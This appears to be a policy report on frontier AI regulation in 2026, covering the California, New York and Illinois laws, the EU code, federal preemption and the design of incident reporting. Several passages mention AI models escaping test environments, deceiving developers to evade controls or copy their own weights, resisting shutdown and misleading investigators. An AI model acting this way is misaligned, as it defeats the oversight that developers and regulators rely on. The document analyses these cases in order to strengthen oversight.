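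European rules may delay or prevent the release of new models in a way that American rules do not. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, reports that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, though, so regulation of frontier models cannot be the whole explanation.

The law can also discourage companies from being candid about safety. California's suit treats OpenAI's past assurances about safe testing as evidence that it deceived the public. That is fair if the assurances were false, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed, and the safest response is to say less about safety wherever the law allows it.

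The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason for having started with SB 53, but a weaker one for going no further once models have broken out of their test environments.

California may soon adopt stricter requirements. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to have their models independently tested during training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI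 to design its own successors. Anthropic had already written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also included shutdown and compulsory outside testing. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign a new bill that includes them.

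## Do separate national and state rules add up?

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and several Asian governments each regulate part of the frontier AI industry, and none can regulate all of it. Their separate rules can still work much like a common one if companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, if legislatures copy one another, or if one government accepts compliance with another's rule in place of its own.

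### Following the strictest rule everywhere

After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, some companies changed their products outside Europe too, and other countries passed similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined whether the AI Act, then a proposal, would have the same effect. It distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws.

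Companies are likely to sell one version of a product everywhere when the EU market is large, its rules are stricter than others, its regulators are competent, customers keep buying despite higher prices or fewer features, and a second version would be expensive. The last condition helps show which rules for frontier models are likely to spread. Developers train a frontier model once, at great cost, so a rule about testing during training affects the model that everyone uses. A rule about the finished service is easier to confine to Europe, because a company can switch off a feature for European users or release the model there later.

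Siegmann and Anderljung thought both effects were likely for parts of the AI Act, while Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* predicted a weaker effect. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for online shopping and social media.

The history of the frontier laws mostly supports the doubters. CSIS traces the American threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. It attributes the similarity between European and American rules to "coevolution", because the same few companies and experts advised both sides. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Company frameworks also match the code closely, but Anthropic published the first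 of them almost two years before the code existed, so some of the influence went from companies to the EU.

American state laws have had a clearer de facto effect. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and designed it to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois together, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Writing one framework takes less work than writing three, and people in any other state or country can read a framework on a public website.

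### Copying between legislatures

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, all three state laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Copying is visible in the wording, since both SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.

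New York had written its own, stricter bill before SB 53 became law, and then amended it to match. CSIS followed the changes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), both by law firms, compare the final texts:

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
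| Heavier duties start at 500 million dollars in revenue | Yes | Yes, replacing a test based on training cost | Yes |
| Casualties that define a catastrophe | More than 50 | More than 50, reduced from 100 | More than 50 |
| Loss of control listed as a risk | Yes | Added by amendment | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Removed | Yes, plus a state hotline |
| Outside audits | Removed before passage | Removed before signing | Required from 2028 |
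| Ban on city and other local rules | Yes | No provision | Yes |

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After its milder version survived industry opposition, legislators elsewhere moved towards it and dropped their stricter clauses. But Illinois copied most of the template and added the audits that California and New York had abandoned, so a template can also be a base for stricter laws.

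When legislatures copy a law, they also copy its gaps. All three laws leave out developers that use less computation, although *California SB 53* (2025) itself states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to legislators if smaller companies' models came to pose such risks. The EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk without a new law.

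### Accepting another government's rule

Under mutual recognition, a government treats compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. All three state laws contain a one-way version for federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's requirement. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. After that, violating the federal standard also violates state law.

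California and New York accept federal compliance in place of their own rules only for incident reports, while Illinois also accepts it for safety frameworks and audits. So far, states have few federal rules to accept. The federal guidance of October 2026 asks for voluntary reports, so it probably isn't strict enough to qualify, and the Super Intelligence Force had not finished designing its own process that month. The clauses already help states defend their laws in court. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a conflicting state law even if Congress did not say so, and a state that accepts federal compliance gives companies less ground for claiming a conflict.

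None of the three recognises compliance with European rules. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have done so by accepting a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements.

### One release in three jurisdictions

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU code and plans to release the model in California, Illinois and the EU on 1 March 2028, after Illinois's main duties take effect.

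| Document or check | California | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Publish | Full text to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment of the model | Publish a summary | Publish a summary | Report to the AI Office |
| Outside examination | Disclose any that took place | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent tests of the model |
| Training-data summary and copyright policy | Not under SB 53 | Not required | Required |
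| Statement of ownership | Not required | File with the state | Not required |

A company can use the same framework and risk assessment in all three jurisdictions with some editing. Each jurisdiction asks the company to describe its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it protects the model's weights. The EU version must also cover harmful manipulation, which the American laws do not list. One web page, published by the release date, can serve as the transparency report for both states.

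The EU's outside evaluation and Illinois's outside audit cannot replace each other. EU evaluators test the model, and they need access by about 2 February if they are to get the recommended 20 working days. Illinois's auditors review a year of the company's conduct to check whether it has followed the law and its own framework. California requires neither, but either one gives the developer something to disclose there.

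The deadlines for reporting incidents after release also differ. California normally allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. Illinois allows 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but its comparison stops in June 2026, before the governor signed the bill. A company would do best to prepare for the shortest deadline.

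The developer might still keep separate documents, because if it published the full European text as its American framework, California and Illinois could arguably fine it for breaking its promises about manipulation, which neither state's law covers. The developer may therefore follow the same safety practices everywhere while keeping its legally binding promises as narrow as each law permits.

### Conflict and cost

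Critics of separate rules usually complain that they form a "patchwork". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, cited about 1,200 state bills as evidence that the 50 states are going in different directions. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* disputes this, citing an Institute for Family Studies survey that found states enacted 276 AI-related laws between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them regulate how private businesses develop or use AI.

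Some of those laws do conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, pointed to online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data a company could use to make them. A developer can meet all three frontier laws, however, by working to the earliest deadline and the most detailed framework. The burden is therefore extra work, most of which falls on companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue.

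The penalties also add up. If a developer publishes the same framework in all three states and breaks it once, from 2028 it could owe 1 million dollars in each, or 3 million in total. A later violation could cost 7 million. These sums are still small for a frontier developer, but three attorneys general would have a reason to investigate.

### Leaving a market

A company cannot escape these laws by moving its headquarters because, as Mondaq notes, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. To avoid them, it would have to give up its customers there. Schruers warned that smaller services might leave states where compliance is too difficult, but he gave no example of a frontier developer doing so.

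There is better evidence of products being withheld in Europe, but the delays GovAI found there also affected the UK, which has no AI Act. In one case the cause was a US federal export directive of 12 June 2026, which blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A strict regulator can protect its public by keeping an unsafe product out, but it then has less influence over how the developer trains the model.

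### Developers out of reach

A developer abroad can ignore a state or national law and still reach people in that state or country by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A California court's judgment would be hard to collect from a developer with no assets in the United States. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, legislators tried to cover cheaper models. New York's bill included models trained on a larger model's output, known as distilled models, but legislators later removed the clause.

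How much this matters depends on how far such models trail the regulated ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate by the research group Epoch AI, put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

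If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January and the law requires its developer to guard against misuse, a model without those safeguards may offer the same skill by July or August, or possibly by April on the general measure. Illinois audits happen once a year, so a downloadable model could overtake the audited one long before the next audit.

The months before open models catch up are useful if someone uses them to prepare. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that Mythos could detect thousands of software flaws, it gave access only to vetted organisations, which could repair their systems first. Estimates of the gap also compare models that people can already buy or download. Laboratories use stronger models internally, and SB 53's framework and reporting duties cover those too, so the law may apply to them well before open developers catch up.

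Governments can reach foreign developers through their suppliers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the rule works, it could lengthen Chinese developers' lag, but it does not require anyone to train a model safely. As when the law binds only one of two labs, the result depends on whether the unregulated developer prefers shared caution or a lead.

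### The fight over federal preemption

A federal law could replace the state rules with one national standard. People disagree over how much state law Congress should displace and what companies should have to do in return. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a "ceiling" prevents them from adding anything.

| Proposal | What it would do to state law | Status in early December 2026 |
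|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz's budget provision, 2025 | Penalise states that enforce AI laws over ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | No court ruling on its legal theory |
| White House framework, March 2026 | End state regulation of AI development | Recommendation to Congress |
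| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Draft, replaced by a narrower bill |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treat state laws that conflict with federal regulation as displaced | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House |
| Lori Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Displace only weaker state laws | Draft without its Republican co-author |

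Most of these come from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and, for the June draft, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). No federal statute yet overrides the three frontier laws.

Federal pressure may already have had some effect on state lawmaking. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July, down from 39 a year earlier. Four state legislatures hold no regular session in even years, which explains part of the drop.

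The White House framework would still let states enforce some laws against frontier developers. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that states could keep using general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. SB 53 would be vulnerable because it regulates development, but California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI, since that suit relies on older laws.

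Companies want predictable rules. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* would draw on the state laws and the EU code for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it displaces the patchwork of state laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in the outcome, object on constitutional grounds in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Californian and New York bills impose costs far beyond those states' borders. They are right that the effects cross state borders, but this also makes a state law useful to the rest of the country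 while Congress does nothing.

Members of both parties oppose broad preemption. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He said at the panel discussion that Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A three-year freeze would be longer than the whole history of American frontier bills, which began with SB 1047's introduction in 2024.

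Safety groups would accept federal preemption of state law under certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow it only where Congress has created a strong federal system, and only for the functions that system performs. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced so much state law.

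The federal bills offer powers that no state has. The June draft required audits by licensed bodies every six months and allowed fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. A statute with those powers would probably reduce risk more than three state laws with small fines. But if Congress froze state action without enacting those powers, the country would have weaker rules than it has now.

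Trahan's floor would avoid that trade, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If federal audits were confidential and took place every six months, while Illinois's were yearly and the company published a summary, a court could reasonably consider either law more protective.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which helps Trahan's version. But they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto the result. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, so Congress may have more than three state frontier laws to displace by the time it votes.

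## How does an incident-reporting system work?

California, New York and Illinois differ on audits, but all three require frontier developers to report serious incidents to officials. Several bills in Congress would create a similar requirement nationally. How much officials learn from the reports depends on who looks for incidents, which ones count, how soon a report is due, who reads it and what happens next.

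People often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
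|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continually | After an event, by a deadline | While the event is unfolding |
| Who communicates | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | A developer to an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Keeping officials aware | Containing and repairing the damage |

If thieves break into a developer's servers, cutting off their access is response, notifying the state is reporting, and warning competitors about the thieves' method is information sharing. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling competitors about a weakness could create a legal duty to report it. It also points out that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on the reports.

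### Noticing an incident

California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, it runs from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by waiting until it is certain. Under both rules, a developer that records little of what its agents do will discover fewer incidents and have to report fewer.

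A legislature can therefore require companies to look for incidents, or rely on other people to notice them. The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents but let them choose the method. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report problems, and keep their records for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen.

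Some incidents leave little evidence. Two of the seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, address this problem. The brief recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution, the ability to trace an agent's actions to the agent and whoever was running it. Without such attribution, a hospital that finds an agent in its network may know only which cloud provider's computers the agent used.

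Outsiders can also report incidents. The web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a confidential portal that developers and members of the public can use. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Reports from outsiders matter most for downloadable models, whose developers cannot see what users do with them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover everyone in the chain from developer to user, because New York's law covers only the developer.

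### Deciding what counts

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. A developer must report:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk becomes real;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or removal, if it results in death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

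Only the last can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it excludes deception that testers set out to provoke.

Requiring reports only after harm occurs keeps the number of reports small and the rule easy to apply, but regulators learn slowly when accidents are rare. Suppose an industry averages one serious accident and 50 near misses a year, and a new safeguard halves both rates. The next year might well pass without an accident, but there was already a 37 per cent chance of that before the safeguard. A fall from 50 near misses to 25, however, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Regulators who count near misses could see within a year that the safeguard works, while those who count only accidents might need decades.

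GovAI's first recommendation is to require reports of near misses. The Forum disagrees, arguing that voluntary sharing is better suited to minor events and early warnings, and that a broad duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Its members would have to write those reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. Volume is still a real problem, because an AI agent may try a forbidden action many times a day and fail each time. But that is a reason to limit the duty to serious near misses.

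Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, tried to write such a rule in the U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). His bill covers a near miss that was reasonably likely to cause serious danger and was averted only by luck, such as an intruder's incompetence. It excludes cases in which the developer's own safeguards worked. This would mean fewer reports, but officials would learn less about which safeguards succeed.

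The rest of the bill is much broader. It would require reports of models that try to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. It would also require reports of dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon, which resembles compulsory information sharing more than incident reporting. Taken literally, the clause on evading safeguards could cover thousands of small failures, so its scope would depend heavily on the guidelines the Commerce Department would have to write.

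GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classed frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research as "security-critical", but proposed compulsory reporting only after a model's release. That limit now looks too narrow, because in 2026 models escaped from tests before their developers had released them.

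### Setting the deadline

A short deadline lets officials warn other possible victims while a warning is still useful, but a longer one gives the company time to find out what happened. The Forum objects to deadlines set as if the company had already found the root cause, because they produce unreliable reports.

Incident-reporting systems usually collect the facts in stages. For cyberattacks, the EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in important sectors to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The EU's code for AI models calls for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains open, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must explain the root cause, and its later deadline gives the company time to investigate.

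California requires less information. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the state's form has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could usually supply those facts within three days and can amend the report later, so the 15-day limit is hard to justify as time for analysis.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Other deadlines | Who receives the report | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? |
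|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | 15 days | 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if life is in danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if life is in danger | Emergency agency and attorney general | No |
| EU Code of Practice, in force | 15 days for most serious harm | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death | AI Office | Yes, within 5 days |
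| China's cybersecurity measures, in force | 4 hours | 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace Administration, or the police and sector regulator | Probably, if losses are large |
| Moran's bill, proposed | 7 days | Faster if serious harm is imminent | Commerce Department | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | 72 hours | 24 hours if life is in danger | Commerce Department | Yes |

In the urgent American cases, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

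The EU has a second set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) explains that Article 73 of the AI Act governs these systems, while Article 55 governs the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. It will have limited effect until the high-risk rules begin, which EU lawmakers have postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office will supervise both (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

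China's shortest deadlines for reporting incidents come from cybersecurity measures that took effect in November 2025. These apply to all network operators and concern damage to networks and data, so they would not cover a model that deceived its developer without harming either. The Interim Measures for generative AI require a company that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities, but set no deadline in hours or days.

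### One theft, seven rules

Suppose at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of a model it sells in the United States and Europe. The intruders can now run the model without its safeguards, but nobody has been hurt.

The developer does not have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois, because those states count a theft of weights as an incident only if it results in death or injury. No other trigger applies, since the model has neither escaped control nor deceived anyone. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 does not apply either, because it concerns agents that act without instructions, and these weights were stolen by people.

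If the developer has signed the EU code, it must tell the AI Office by Saturday 6 March. Moran's bill, if passed, would require a report to the Commerce Department by Monday 8 March. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a deadline of 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. A Chinese developer in the same position might have until 1 p.m. on the day of the discovery, since China's measures cover thefts that cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

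A developer whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must also tell investors about the theft within four business days of deciding that it is material to them. Shareholders could therefore learn of the theft even when California's emergency office had no right to be told.

Now suppose that in August a criminal gang uses the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, so the developer must report it to the states, five months after officials could have warned hospitals. Even then, the developer must first learn that the gang used its model, which is difficult without reliable attribution.

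The outcome would also differ if the model had deceived its developer to copy out its own weights. If the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, all three states would require a report even though nobody was hurt.

The bill New York passed in 2025 avoided this gap. It covered theft of weights that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final text covers only a theft "that results in death or bodily injury". The amendments that brought New York into line with California therefore removed one of the bill's most useful reporting triggers.

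A better trigger than injury would be any theft that gives an outsider a working copy of a frontier model. The injury requirement has some justification, because a state emergency office can't recover stolen weights and a company that loses its most valuable property already has good reason to call the FBI. But officials could warn hospitals and banks, and the company might prefer to keep quiet about its poor security.

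### Who receives the report

A report can go to a body that can punish companies or to one that cannot. Illinois sends each report to both its emergency agency and the attorney general, who enforces the state's act. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the new office in the financial regulator to consider passing the reports it receives to the attorney general. Officials with enforcement powers can act at once, but companies may tell them less.

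In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

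Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report near misses and unsafe conditions. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they send alerts about urgent hazards to the people who can fix them. The system has received more than 2 million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years.

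Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, which makes it easy to hide who wrote a report. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about a model that found a new software flaw and escaped from a test might identify the developer even if it left out the company's name. An AI incident-reporting system would probably work best if individual engineers could report to it without their company being able to find out who did.

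*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice of sending reports to a regulator or a non-regulator as one of the main design questions. A government could do both, by requiring reports of serious events to a regulator and running a separate, voluntary channel for everything else. The American voluntary channels of October 2026 resemble that voluntary channel, although one of the agencies behind them is an intelligence service.

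### Who else may see it

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California officials may still share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. Moran's bill would give ten congressional leaders and committee chairs notice of every report, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing and within 30 days otherwise.

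Keeping incident reports secret encourages companies to report more fully and keeps details of unfixed weaknesses from attackers. But it also leaves customers unaware of failures at companies they rely on, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on a report. One compromise would be to keep each report secret until the developer has fixed the fault, then publish a version without sensitive details.

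### Punishment and candour

Penalties for not reporting can push companies to report incidents, but fear of the consequences can keep them silent. Suppose a company has caused an incident nobody else knows about. If it reports the incident, it expects to lose 50 million dollars in lawsuits. If it hides the incident, there is a one-in-five chance that someone will find out, and it would then pay the same 50 million plus a fine for not reporting. A safe harbour that stops plaintiffs from using the report as evidence might reduce the cost of reporting to 20 million.

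| Fine for hiding the incident | Expected cost of hiding | Reporting costs 50 million | Reporting costs 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million dollars, once | 10.2 million | Hides | Hides |
| 2 million dollars a day for 60 days | 34 million | Hides | Reports |

In this example, neither the larger fine nor the safe harbour is enough without the other.

California's million-dollar fine for failing to report applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no specified fine. Moran's bill would allow fines of up to 2 million dollars and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. It would also bar courts from using a report against the company that filed it, and bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate or take enforcement action against that company.

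The bill would not protect the company from evidence that investigators found independently, and officials could use a report to prevent danger to the public. But the bill's ban on regulatory use of reports is very broad. A company might put every damaging fact in its report and then force each state to prove that it learned the same facts elsewhere. A narrower rule, like the one in aviation, would protect honest mistakes that a company reported promptly, but not recklessness or deliberate concealment.

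GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which is sensible because nobody knows how AI companies would respond to them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests another incentive for a voluntary system, a deposit that developers would pay when they joined and get back in instalments if they took part in good faith. The EU offers weaker reassurance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's engineers more than its lawyers, because a plaintiff might still use the facts in the report.

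US cybersecurity law already includes a similar bargain. A 2022 statute directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It rewards companies for reporting before anyone asks by limiting how their reports can be used against them. If a company doesn't report and the agency has to subpoena the information, officials may pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators.

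Cybersecurity also shows how large an incident-reporting system can become and how long it can take to build. The agency estimated in 2024 that its rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file about 210,000 reports by 2033 at a total cost of 2.6 billion dollars, or about 12,000 dollars per report. It then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal cyber-reporting requirements, in force or proposed, so one attack could require a company to file several reports in different formats. An AI system would cover far fewer companies, and Congress still has time to settle on a single reporting form.

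### Investigating and correcting the cause

An initial report may establish only that something happened. The reporting system's designer must decide whether the developer or an outsider investigates the cause. The developer knows its systems best and can start immediately, but it may favor an explanation that blames a contractor or a misconfigured server over one that blames its management.

The state laws require officials to review reports but don't require anyone to investigate the cause. The EU code requires the developer to analyze the root cause. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither the state laws nor the EU code requires.

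The National Transportation Safety Board plays that role in American transport. It investigates accidents but does not set rules or impose fines, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages. It has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations, and recipients have adopted roughly four out of five. The transport secretary can refuse a recommendation but must respond within 90 days, which puts the refusal on record.

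AI incidents would pose extra difficulties for investigators. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. An investigator therefore can't rely on a model's account of its own conduct, and logs of its actions are better evidence if the developer kept them.

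Correction is the weakest part of the existing rules. European signatories must describe the corrective measures they have taken or recommend, but California does not require developers to propose or carry out any unless their own frameworks commit them to do so. GovAI's last recommendation is that developers plan fixes, that someone check whether they made them, and that the whole industry learn from the incidents.

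### Passing on lessons, and counting incidents

Other developers need to know about a failure before they repeat it. The states plan to publish only anonymous yearly summaries, due from January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. A serious incident in Illinois in February 2027 might not appear in the state's summary for almost two years. A technical alert that described the fault without naming the company could go out within days, as NASA's hazard alerts do. Developers can also warn one another through the Forum, but only its members take part.

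Public databases try to collect what official systems miss. The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation's archives, on the principle that companies repeat mistakes when no one keeps a record of them. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems in use but did not track near misses. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would have the federal standards institute accept voluntary, confidential reports from companies, researchers and civil society groups. It would give reports of the same event a single identifier, so that one failure is not counted several times.

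Incident databases are easier to combine if they use the same definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which AI leads to harm and an "AI hazard" as one in which it could plausibly do so. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using those terms for an American reporting centre. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The items include what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the European Commission seeks to align its own incident monitoring with the OECD's work wherever possible.

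A shared format makes reports comparable, but the number of reports still doesn't measure how often AI fails. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that independent databases rely mainly on news coverage. They miss failures inside companies and record more incidents when journalists become interested. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and a database records 10 per cent of them. If 80 happen the next year and it records 25 per cent, its count doubles from 10 to 20, although incidents have fallen by a fifth.

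Official systems also miss incidents. NASA warns against using its aviation reports to calculate how common a hazard is, because submitting them is voluntary. Compulsory reporting captures more incidents, but companies still overlook some and conceal others. A regulator could estimate how many incidents it misses by having auditors search a random sample of developers' logs for events that should have been reported.

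## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

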